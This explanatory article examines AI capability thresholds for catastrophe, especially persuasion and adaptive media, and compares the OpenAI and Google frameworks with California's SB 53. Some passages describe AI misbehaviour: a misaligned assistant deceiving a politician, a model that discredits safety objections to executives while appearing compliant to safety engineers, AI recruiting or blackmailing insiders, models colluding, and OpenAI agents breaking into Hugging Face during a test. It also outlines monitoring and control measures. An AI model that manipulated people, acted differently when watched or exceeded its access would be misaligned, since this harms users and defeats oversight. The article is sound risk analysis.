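# Capability thresholds for AI-enabled catastrophe: persuasion, adaptive media and other jumps

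## What is a capability threshold, and what counts as a catastrophe?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government judges that an AI model could, without safeguards, contribute to severe harm. OpenAI published its first set of thresholds in December 2023, and Google followed in May 2024. Developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protection before release or further training. Most thresholds concern weapons, cyber attacks and the automation of AI research. Two other abilities also come up in arguments about catastrophe. One is persuading people to take drastic action, meaning an act with grave or irreversible consequences that they would probably not have taken otherwise. The other is generating adaptive media.

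Adaptive media is text, sound, images or video that a system chooses or generates to fit a viewer's measured reactions, which may include biometric signals (body measurements such as gaze, heart rate or skin conductance). In a closed loop, the system measures a reaction, changes its output in response and measures again, so two people who start the same film may see different versions of it.

### How much harm is a catastrophe?

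There is no agreed figure for how much harm counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". OpenAI replaced the vague "many" in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or the same amount of economic damage. OpenAI describes this as a deliberately high bar and leaves lesser harms to its other safety work.

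Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, gives no figure for the scale of harm. Its misuse thresholds depend on additional expected harm at "severe scale", a term it comes closest to defining by contrast with a lower grade of harm that is "significant but not severe". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a small added chance of a very large disaster can count.

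Legislators have set a much lower bar for what counts as a catastrophe. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which obliges large developers to publish how they set their thresholds, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Another version of the bill, summarised in an analysis by the California State Assembly, put the number of people at more than 100.

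OpenAI now works with both lines at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet the Californian law and European rules, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, and OpenAI notes there that its own Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. It does: the two money figures are more than a hundredfold apart. The higher line may move as well. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models; OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems during a test.)

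For persuasion, the type of harm a definition counts may matter more than the amount it requires. The definitions with figures count casualties and dollars, and a manipulated election could cause few casualties and little financial loss. California also requires that the incident involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. Suppose a political group uses a model to write the messages that set off a riot, and sixty people die. The death toll would exceed California's threshold, but the incident would not qualify because the model did none of these things. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list in 2025 because, in its view, the risks did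 not fit its definition of severe harm. Google keeps harmful manipulation among its thresholds, as does Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

### From a path to harm to a threshold

Google sets a threshold in two steps. It first traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. It then looks for the minimal set of abilities a model must have to follow such a path. That set is the threshold, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

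For example, someone attacking a power grid has to find a flaw in the control software, write code that exploits it, get into the network and stay unnoticed. If many criminals can do everything except find the flaw, a model that finds such flaws would let them carry out the attack. The threshold should therefore be set at the ability to find those flaws, regardless of how well the model does chemistry.

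The weakness is the word "foreseeable", because nobody sets a threshold for a path to catastrophe they haven't thought of. OpenAI was fairly open about this in 2023, describing its categories as a minimal set of tripwires for any catastrophe its staff could reasonably envision and calling the levels within them speculative.

A test score alone does not show whether a model has reached a threshold. Models improve between full rounds of testing, so Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to give advance warning. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores in advance for its automated tests, and an internal group of leaders then weighs those scores alongside other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model. In some cases OpenAI has treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out. A statement that a model "has reached" a level can therefore mean either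 that the company concluded the model has the capability or that it could not rule this out.

In a newer proposal, reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI called in November 2026 for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities in general. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building anything stronger. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model does. One proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A threshold of this kind is not tied to a particular weapon or crime, and it does not identify which harm to prepare for.

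### A claim about the model without its safeguards

Google defines its critical capability levels (CCLs) as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". In 2023, OpenAI similarly distinguished between pre-mitigation and post-mitigation risk, and planned to measure both by running the same tests on different versions of a model. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, testers try to approximate what a determined adversary could get out of a model. They use a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, run it at its strongest settings, and give it the best supporting software they can find.

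Judging a model without its safeguards makes sense, even though the public will only use it with them on, because safeguards fail. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. A thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produced, which amount to the model itself) may be able to remove whatever safeguards its developer trained into it. Developers therefore need to know what the model can do without safeguards before they can say how strong the safeguards must be.

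A model that crosses a threshold may still be fit for release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cyber attack because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by preparing the model for release with stronger safeguards.

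Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI regards any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of models already in use. A model that tests below the threshold may be over it a few months later, with no further training.

### Capability, propensity and uplift

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it, and propensity is how often the model does that thing in ordinary use. A model can be high in one and low in the other. For example, one model could write a highly effective blackmail letter but never does so unasked, while another often flatters and misleads its users to little effect. For manipulation, capability is called efficacy, meaning how well the attempts work.

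Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they already had. Suppose a cult recruiter wins over 4 of every 1,000 strangers by letter and 6 of every 1,000 with a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is 2 per 1,000. The size of the uplift depends on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures it against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind (2026) reported a manipulation experiment that used a non-AI condition as the baseline.

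A baseline fixed in the past keeps the threshold from moving as the world gets used to AI. But when deciding whether to release a model, Google and OpenAI also consider what rival models already offer. By that comparison, another dangerous model may add little risk, even if its uplift over the 2021 baseline is large. Each company can reason this way about the others. OpenAI tries to limit this effect by promising that if it relaxes its safeguards because of a competitor's release, it will still keep them more protective than the competitor's.

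Propensity matters most when no human intends any harm. In misuse, the intent to do harm comes from a person who uses the model. In misalignment, the model itself pursues ends that its developers and users did not want. OpenAI lists refusals, monitoring of use and limiting access to trusted people as safeguards against malicious users. Its safeguards against a misaligned model are evidence that the model follows instructions and shares human values, oversight of its actions, and permissions tight enough to leave it no channel through which to do harm. Google will in some cases accept a model that has reached its early-warning level for misalignment if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. A model's good behaviour is less reassuring in the case of misuse, because the user may find a way round it.

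Google classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, but a misaligned model could use the same ability to get an employee to hand over a password or approve a suspicious change. OpenAI allows for this by including successful social engineering, which is tricking people into giving access or information, in its description of models that act on their own over long periods. Some cases fit neither misuse nor misalignment well. If a chatbot goes along with a distressed user's delusion because training rewarded agreement, nobody has misused it, and it is hard to argue that it pursued a goal of its own.

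### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is using communication, fair or unfair, to change what someone believes or does. A chatbot persuades a customer if it correctly explains the fees on two savings accounts and she switches banks as a result.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting weaknesses instead of giving good reasons. Here the chatbot has noticed that the customer is lonely and tells her that a real friend would trust its advice and switch tonight.

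Deception means causing a false belief in order to get some result. For example, the chatbot tells her that her current bank is about to fail, even though the bank is sound.

Coercion works by threat: switch, or your employer will see your private messages. Her opinion of the two banks need not change at all.

These categories overlap. A lie that gets a customer to move her money is both manipulation and deception. But deception also covers cases where nobody is selling anything, such as a model that hides a flaw in its own code from the people testing it. In 2023 OpenAI put its tests for deception under the heading of persuasion, which blurs the distinction between the two. Californian law, by contrast, lists extortion and theft by false pretence, which are criminal forms of coercion and deception, among the routes to catastrophe, but does not list persuasion as such.

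The developers' definitions do not specify where fair influence ends and manipulation begins. Google's threshold is based mostly on effect, namely a model's power to change beliefs and behaviour when the stakes are high. OpenAI refers to the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. Neither definition gives an evaluator a way to distinguish a manipulative message from an honest one that is also effective, and neither does an experiment that records only how far opinions moved.

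### When is a jump qualitative?

Abilities can improve by degrees and still change, rather suddenly, what people can do with them. This can happen in three ways.

AI may make it possible to do something no one could do before. One example would be an AI that could talk almost anyone who answers the phone into handing over their savings, since no human swindler comes close to that. OpenAI reserves its Critical level for this sort of change, a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

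AI may make an act almost free. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human work, as OpenAI pointed out in 2023, but a model could bring the cost of any persuasion up to its own level of skill close to zero. A campaign of a million half-hour conversations would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working full time for a year. A model would replace that labour with a computing bill. It is debatable whether this is a difference in kind, and OpenAI's own criteria could support either answer. Its High level is for abilities that significantly increase an existing risk, which seems to describe cheaper propaganda. But it counts a risk as "net new" if the outcome was previously out of reach at that scale, for that actor or for that cost.

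An act may also become reliable. Google's threshold for manipulation requires that a model change beliefs and behaviour "systematically", so occasional success would not meet it. Reliability matters because many plans need several people to say yes. If a fraud depends on persuading five employees in turn, and each attempt works 30% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about once in 400 tries. At 90% per attempt, it succeeds 59% of the time. Tripling the success rate of each attempt therefore makes the plan 243 times as likely to work. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they might not be. If employees are more willing to go along once their colleagues have agreed, the plan is more likely to succeed than the figures suggest.

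## How could persuasion or adaptive media lead to a catastrophe?

Persuasion causes harm only when people act on it, and arguments that AI persuasion could end in catastrophe differ mostly in how many people have to act. A model might shift the beliefs of a whole population, mislead a few leaders who rely on it for advice, or win the help of insiders with access to weapons, money or infrastructure. It might also push a tiny share of a very large user base to violence or self-harm.

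Adaptive media would mostly strengthen these four routes. It could hold people's attention for longer and would supply feedback on what influences them. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay, Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour, with people reporting their opinions afterwards. She also noted that what people say they believe right after a chat may not be what they believe. A headset that tracked gaze and pulse would collect reactions continuously without paying anyone, but those reactions wouldn't necessarily show a change in belief either.

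### Shifting the beliefs of a whole population

For persuasion or adaptive media to cause a catastrophe, a model has to reach most of the population and change what the average person believes. The change must last long enough to affect how people vote, fight or obey, and opponents must fail to counter it with their own models. The new beliefs must then lead to a disaster, such as a war or a dictatorship that nobody can remove.

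The premise about the average person seems fairly well supported. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive in text than expert humans on policy questions and charitable giving. *Weaponising AI for political persuasion* (Olejnik) cites chatbot experiments around recent American, Canadian and Polish elections, and says a brief conversation can shift voters more than a professional campaign video.

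Barnes found no clear example of an easy way to influence people at scale. Only about 5% of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and the propaganda studies she looked at had found small effects, such as 1 or 2 points of vote share. Friends and spouses probably move opinions much more, but their time is limited and they have their own opinions. A companion bot could spend months with each of millions of people, promoting the opinions its owner chose.

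Barnes tried to say how good such a bot would have to be. After some months, her "moderately competent" companion would influence half of the people who try it about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner does. Half of people would come to trust her "highly competent" persuader, also an AI, above all other sources for at least a few days, even after a warning that it may be lying to them. She gave the companion a 30% chance, and the persuader a 15% chance, of being technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans, but called these numbers "very made-up".

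Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, had already written about "persuasion tools", including software that tests propaganda on different audiences, feeds that select people's news, chatbots, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. He saw ideologies as competing for followers, and expected better tools to leave fewer, stronger ideologies. But he expected progress to be slow and defences to improve. His main claim was that society would get somewhat worse at working out what is true, just when it had to agree on what to do about AI. He put about a 5% chance on this mattering more than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

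Barnes extended the argument about competition between ideologies to how parents raise their children. Believers often fail to pass their views on to their children, but a highly persuasive AI might help them succeed. Parents who feared a rival group's AI would then have a reason to shield their children from all outside influences. Society could split into groups that no longer listen to each other, or settle into a stable authoritarian state. Even so, she rated the threat from persuasion at perhaps a tenth of that from more standard alignment failures.

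If everyone has persuasion tools, their effects may largely cancel out. A commenter under *slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expected that many more people would try to persuade others, which would spread power more widely. Another replied that whoever owns the most expensive machines could just as well use them to take power from everyone else. The outcome depends largely on whether rival groups get models of similar quality and on who controls the communication channels.

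The weakest step in the argument is the one from changed beliefs to disaster. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, concedes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. Even a successful campaign would only change who governs. For a catastrophe to follow, the winner would have to start a war or abolish elections, and soldiers, police and judges would have to go along.

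This route usually needs a government, party or company to misuse AI by choosing the message it spreads. Barnes describes a version without such a misuser, in which developers train assistants on customer feedback and the assistants learn to tell people what they already believe. That would harden people's opinions without steering them toward any particular view.

### Misleading a few decision-makers

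An AI may need to persuade only one leader, because a single leader can do a great deal of damage. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI assistant has been right for a long time. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the assistant tells him, falsely, that his longtime adviser is undermining him. His chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think-tank report criticizes the adviser's record, and constituents are sending angry letters. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the assistant gives him the weakest it can find, and almost everything else he has seen also traces back to the same AI.

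The argument assumes that leaders routinely consult AI and trust it because it has usually been right. It also assumes that the model has an aim of its own, or one that somebody planted in it, and that nobody with independent information can reach the leaders in time. Finally, the decisions the model can steer this way have to be important enough to add up to a catastrophe. The post deliberately takes a pessimistic case, in which training doesn't reliably control what models aim at and different models may collude.

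The post answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI slowly. The post replies that they already have it, citing the American defence secretary's announcement in January 2026 that the model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The second objection is that people are stubborn. The post replies that people believe what is useful to believe, and that it will usually be useful to believe a very capable assistant. A politician who double-checks everything, for example, will lose ground to rivals who don't. The third objection is that the truth will come out. The post replies that tobacco executives maintained for a long time that smoking was safe, and that an assistant that summarises the news can leave out the correction.

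AI companies are an obvious place for this to happen. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists "leadership manipulation" as a risk to test for. In its example, a model subtly discredits safety objections when it talks to executives, while appearing compliant to safety engineers. The company could then release something dangerous without anyone noticing that the model had behaved differently with each group.

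The best criticism of *Powerful misaligned AIs* came from a commenter who compared AI assistants to human technical advisers. Such advisers are often biased, for instance towards exaggerating threats in their own field, and democracies have survived them. The commenter asked what catastrophic idea an AI could convince people of that a human adviser could not. The author had no specific answer, but suggested that many individually harmless decisions might together be catastrophic. The author also thought that AI would have far more reach than any human adviser, because leaders would get most of what they read through it.

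That reply explains why the influence could be large, but not what catastrophe it could cause. Another commenter brought up a real case in which British police banned Israeli fans from a football match, partly because an AI had invented a previous visit by the team. The false output influenced an official decision, but people outside the police found the error, and the local police chief resigned.

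The weakest step in the scenario is therefore the failure of independent checks. The post itself suggests giving governments several AIs with conflicting goals, placed so that they can catch each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories through which copies of one model could coordinate. It leaves open whether a second AI would want to expose the first.

By the end of the exchange the commenter accepted that people would be tempted to defer to AIs this capable, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. If a leader follows a model because it is usually right, a threshold based on how well the model argues will miss the danger. Evaluators need to know how often the leader defers to the model, how much of the leader's information passes through it, and whether the model has any tendency to abuse that position. A misaligned model fits this route best, though a foreign state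 could get the same result by tampering with a model's training data to give it a secret loyalty.

### Winning over insiders

Some plans fail without a person who can open a door, approve a payment or sign off a software change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew attention to this in his book *Superintelligence*, which lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, gain support and steer what people do. Bostrom also thought that an AI without this power might develop it if it was good enough at AI research. In that case, a persuasion test on today's model would be a poor guide to how persuasive the same system would be after it had improved itself.

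Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Recruiting an insider takes much less skill, since human spies manage it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's wider argument on the grounds that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. For example, elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

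Humans could also misuse persuasion tools. In one scenario in Martin, *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, these tools make it easy to recruit technically skilled people for mass-casualty attacks. Terrorist groups would then have less need to train their own experts.

Whoever is behind the plan has to identify the right insider, get that person to help, and avoid being reported or stopped by other controls. The plan is most vulnerable to being reported by people who refuse. If, for illustration, each approach succeeds 1% of the time and 5% of those who refuse report it, the chance of gaining one recruit before the first report is about 17%. If the job takes two recruits, because the system requires two people to authorise a launch or a payment, the chance drops to about 3%. With a 10% success rate, the chances rise to about 69% for one recruit and 48% for two. Requiring two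 people therefore protects much less against a good recruiter than against a mediocre one.

Getting to 10% with strangers would be hard. Barnes argued that evolution should have made people resistant to quick manipulation by parties they have no reason to trust. *levels of superpersuasion* adds that even a brilliant system may not achieve much in 500 words, just as a far superhuman chess program that could use only half its pieces would lose to a mediocre player. These arguments apply less to an AI that an insider has talked to every day for a year.

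A model could also use cruder methods, such as bribery or blackmail. A commenter under *my brush with superhuman persuasion* observed that these can get someone's help without convincing them that the plan is good. Blackmail depends more on finding secrets than on arguing well, so a model could be good at it even if it is a mediocre persuader.

### Moving a tiny share of a huge user base

In the last route, nobody plans the catastrophe. A chatbot has an enormous number of users, and a few of them are already close to doing something terrible. Long conversations lead some of these users to act, the developer's safeguards miss them, and the resulting harm is large enough, in total or in a single case, to count as catastrophic. *Powerful misaligned AIs* mentions people whom chatbots have already drawn into psychosis.

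A model that agrees too readily with its users could cause this without anyone intending it. Someone could also cause it deliberately, by searching for vulnerable people and manipulating them one at a time.

Adaptive media matters most in Martin's "Heaven on Earth" scenario, in which companies compete for attention with lifelike virtual companions and content fitted to each person. Many people become addicted, which leads to neglect and developmental disorders, and then to acts of violence. Marginalised people are worst affected. By the time governments try to regulate the product, too much of the economy depends on it. The scenario assumes that such media is compulsive. It also assumes that compulsion leads to violence in more than a few cases, which is much less certain.

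The argument is weakest where it counts many separate harms as one catastrophe. California's definition of catastrophe covers only single incidents, so a hundred separate tragedies would not qualify. The total harm across all cases could still be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A single case could also be enough if the person affected had access to something that kills many others, such as a dangerous pathogen.

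### Why one threshold cannot cover both averages and tails

Whether a persuasive model changes the result of an election depends partly on how many voters talk to it. In a hypothetical electorate of 100 million, a candidate has 48% support, and a model shifts the opinion of the people who talk to it towards the candidate by 5 points on average. If every voter talks to the model and 5 in every 100 change sides, the candidate gains 5 million votes and wins with 53%. The same average shift could also mean that everyone warms to the candidate slightly and few people change their vote. If only one voter in ten talks to the model, the average shift across the electorate is half a point, and the candidate loses with 48.5%.

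Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and a 1-in-10-million chance of moving each of them to drastic action. On average, it would move 120 people to act. If the same chance applied afresh every week, there would be 6,240 cases a year.

Even if each of those 120 people had swung the full 100 points on an opinion scale, the average across all users would move by only one hundred-thousandth of a point. An ordinary experiment is also too small to find them. Among the 6,923 people in the experiments that Clark describes, the expected number of such cases is 0.0007. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, a researcher would need to test about 30 million people and find no cases.

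A model can even increase the number of people who do something drastic without changing the average person's readiness to do it. Suppose this readiness follows a bell curve, and only people more than 5.2 standard deviations above the average act. That is about 1 person in 10 million, or 120 of the users. If the chatbot calms some people and inflames others, so that the curve becomes 5% wider around the same average, the number rises to about 440. An evaluator who looked only at the average would miss this increase. Real vulnerability may not follow a bell curve, so these numbers are only illustrative.

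A threshold for mass persuasion should combine the average effect with the number of people a model can reach. Google's requirement that a model change beliefs and behaviour "systematically" fits mass persuasion reasonably well. A threshold for drastic action by a few users should use the rate of severe cases per million users, including rates among people who were already unwell. A developer could look for warning signs by testing on simulated users, but would have to learn the actual rate from real use after release.

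Insider recruitment needs a separate measure of how often a model succeeds against wary people who have been told to report approaches. How persuasive a model is to paid volunteers on average is a poor guide to this, because volunteers have nothing to lose by agreeing.

### Smaller harms that compound

In all four routes, one ability leads to one disaster. Bales thinks catastrophe could also come from many lesser harms that make each other worse, which he calls a polycrisis. He defines catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship. This is a far higher bar than any of the official definitions set. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the start, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an AI with insatiable ambitions.

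He argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, including disinformation, cyberattacks, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth, and that these will interact and together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. In his view, the combined damage could be bad enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe.

Bales argues that harms could lead to catastrophe mainly by interacting, because some weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people may be too well protected to notice how bad things have become. Persuasion can contribute to what he calls a degraded epistemic environment, where people believe false things, distrust reliable sources and can't agree on what the problem is.

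As a hypothetical example, suppose a government can handle 10 units of trouble a year and faces 8, with 4 from cyberattacks and 4 from unemployment. Disinformation then adds only 1 unit, but the distrust it causes reduces the government's capacity to 7. The government now faces 9 units and can't handle 2 of them.

From there Bales sees three ways to a catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain so much power that nobody can take it back. Societies could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests or optimize for poor measures of success, until people can no longer correct the results. Or an AI that would have failed against a healthy society could seize power from a weakened one.

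One reply to Barnes describes a version of this that needs no impressive new technology. In this scenario, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, and nobody builds a charismatic companion bot. The governments and movements with the best tools gain influence year after year. Kokotajlo's expectation of gradual decline is closer to this view than to the idea of a sudden jump.

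The polycrisis is weak as a forecast, because Bales argues only that it is plausible enough to study and deliberately concentrates on interactions that make things worse. He admits that other interactions could help, for example if a dramatic AI accident led to careful regulation. Martin rates a similar category, "decay", as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity, because it has no obvious path to an existential catastrophe except through the spread of dangerous weapons technology. Martin says these ratings rest on intuition.

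That exception makes thresholds matter again. A society that has become poor and mistrustful can stay that way for a long time without collapsing, but it may not survive if small groups can also make a plague. Bales similarly says that a polycrisis would lower the level of capability an AI needs to take over. The two views are less opposed than they look, because a jump in ability does more damage in a society that is already struggling. A threshold that was safe in one decade could therefore be too high in the next.

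The polycrisis exposes a gap in how developers use thresholds. Each company tests its own models, one ability at a time, to see whether that ability could cause severe harm. Ten companies could each release a model that passes, and the combined effect on public trust could still be serious, which no test of a single model would reveal.

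## How do developers and governments decide where a threshold lies?

Developers usually start with a disaster scenario and work backwards to the capability an AI would need to make it possible. The steps from that capability to a safeguard are easiest to follow in a hypothetical example.

### One scenario, from story to safeguard

Suppose a president wants to abolish term limits, which would let him stay in office for life, but has to win a referendum to do it. His party pays for a model to hold private conversations with undecided voters in the last two weeks of the campaign.

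For this plan to work, the model has to change how strangers intend to vote, and the change has to last until polling day. The model doesn't have to make videos or invent policies. A threshold for this scenario might therefore be a shift of 5 percentage points in voting intention that lasts two weeks. Neither Google's framework nor OpenAI's gives such a figure for persuasion.

The alert threshold has to be lower, by an amount that depends on how fast models improve between assessments. If the average shift grows by half a point a month and assessments are four months apart, the alert threshold should be no higher than 3 points, or 2 if the test can be wrong by a point. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold when progress is too fast for the existing margin. It does a full assessment before a model's first external release, and repeats it for a later version only if the new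 abilities could undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff work out how close it is to the critical capability level (CCL) and write a response plan, which will usually involve safeguards. Reaching the threshold does not automatically stop anything. If the staff think the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is sensible if the first threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company change a threshold just after a model has reached it.

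If the model reaches the critical capability level, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that a release is safe enough. Reviewers consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what rival models can already do. Possible safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, acting against abusive accounts, fixing jailbreaks and verifying users' identities.

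Refusals work less well against persuasion than against weapons. A request for help with a nerve agent is suspicious by itself, but a president's party could ask for a million friendly replies to voters worried about their pensions without any single request looking suspicious. The developer is more likely to notice that one customer is running thousands of conversations that all push the same vote. Monitoring accounts is therefore more useful here than refusing individual requests, but it doesn't work if the party runs a stolen copy of the model on its own machines.

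These decisions involve a lot of judgement. Google admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The second must list the ways the harm could happen and match each to specific safeguards. The group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject.

### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

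In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) set its persuasion thresholds by asking what grade of human persuasion a model could make available to anyone at almost no cost. The rules in the last column applied to the level a model reached with its safeguards on.

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reasoning | What OpenAI could do with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect | Release it |
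| Medium | Like typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a random person | It would help biased journalists, campaigns and ordinary scammers, much like a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce | Release it |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a superhuman threat, useful for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | Neither release it nor develop it further |

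For the Low and Medium levels, OpenAI compared the model with articles and conversations, which researchers can test on volunteers. For High, it compared the model with a person, a "country-wide change agent", but didn't explain who counts as one. Presumably it meant someone like the leader of a mass movement. Such a leader also has followers, an organisation and press coverage, and has probably been lucky, so a model could write equally good speeches and still change nothing. An experiment that gave both the same audience would be fair, but it would leave out much of what made the leader influential.

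There is also a big gap between the persuasiveness of an op-ed and that of a national leader. A model could be more persuasive than nearly every professional campaigner and still not clearly be High. The experiments with 6,923 people fall in this gap. AI systems out-persuaded human experts, which puts them above typical human persuasiveness, but the results don't show that a model could bring about change across a country.

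The Critical level does not compare the model with humans. It depends on how many people the model can convince and on what it gets them to do, and both parts are vague. OpenAI gave no number for "almost anyone". "Natural interest" is no clearer, since a person who gives money to charity acts against her financial interest and may be glad she did. The level also misses rare but terrible effects. A model that could talk one person in a thousand into drastic action would be far below Critical, although that would be 1.2 million people among 1.2 billion users.

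Still, the scheme committed OpenAI to withholding any model that reached High for persuasion with its safeguards on, whatever its scores for weapons or cyber attack.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe by OpenAI's definition and new, meaning out of reach without frontier AI. It must also be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy. OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*.

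OpenAI didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion had failed. It referred to its definition of severe harm and argued that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the category would be replaced by the Model Spec (a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI also pointed to its work with C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where a piece of media came from, and to its support for state laws on the same subject.

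OpenAI didn't include persuasion in its second list either. That list, called "research categories", covers abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons, even though OpenAI believes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so difficulty of measurement alone can't explain why persuasion was left off. The list does cover some related abilities, such as deceiving the people who oversee a model, which comes under "undermining safeguards", but it has no category for persuading the public.

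Since April 2025, no level of persuasive ability has been enough to block a release under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is a large practical change. Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". That goes a bit further than OpenAI did, because the company still regards these as risks and has policies against them.

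OpenAI's argument that society should deal with persuasion risks is reasonable for the old Medium level. Banks can warn customers about scams, and election authorities can require campaigns to disclose who paid for a message. The argument is poor for the old Critical level, because a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests could also convince the judges, journalists and officials who would have to organise society's response.

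The replacements don't fill the gap either. A label showing a video's origin doesn't help someone who is chatting with a bot and already knows it's a bot. Rules against political campaigning bind OpenAI's customers but won't stop someone who has stolen the model. An investigation of misuse begins after people have the model, whereas the purpose of a threshold is to prepare before they get it.

In OpenAI's defence, a threshold set at catastrophe wouldn't catch the everyday harms that the Model Spec covers, such as a model that flatters its users into bad decisions. But the company could have kept the threshold alongside the Model Spec.

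### What the 2026 revision has changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. The announcement followed the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that the Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyber attack. The new approach relies on monitoring models, aligning them better and limiting what they can access, and the announcement did not mention persuasion.

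The monitoring looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to stronger automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. The monitoring wouldn't necessarily flag a long, friendly conversation that slowly changes someone's mind.

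The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI tests for cyber abilities and has had thresholds for them since 2023. If it can still misjudge a model's cyber abilities, it could easily misjudge a model's ability to persuade, for which it no longer has a threshold. The Next Web also reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July.

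OpenAI had not published a new version of the framework by 1 December 2026. When it classified Astra as Critical in September, it still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during use by its own staff, and protections against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. The August announcement has therefore not yet brought persuasion back.

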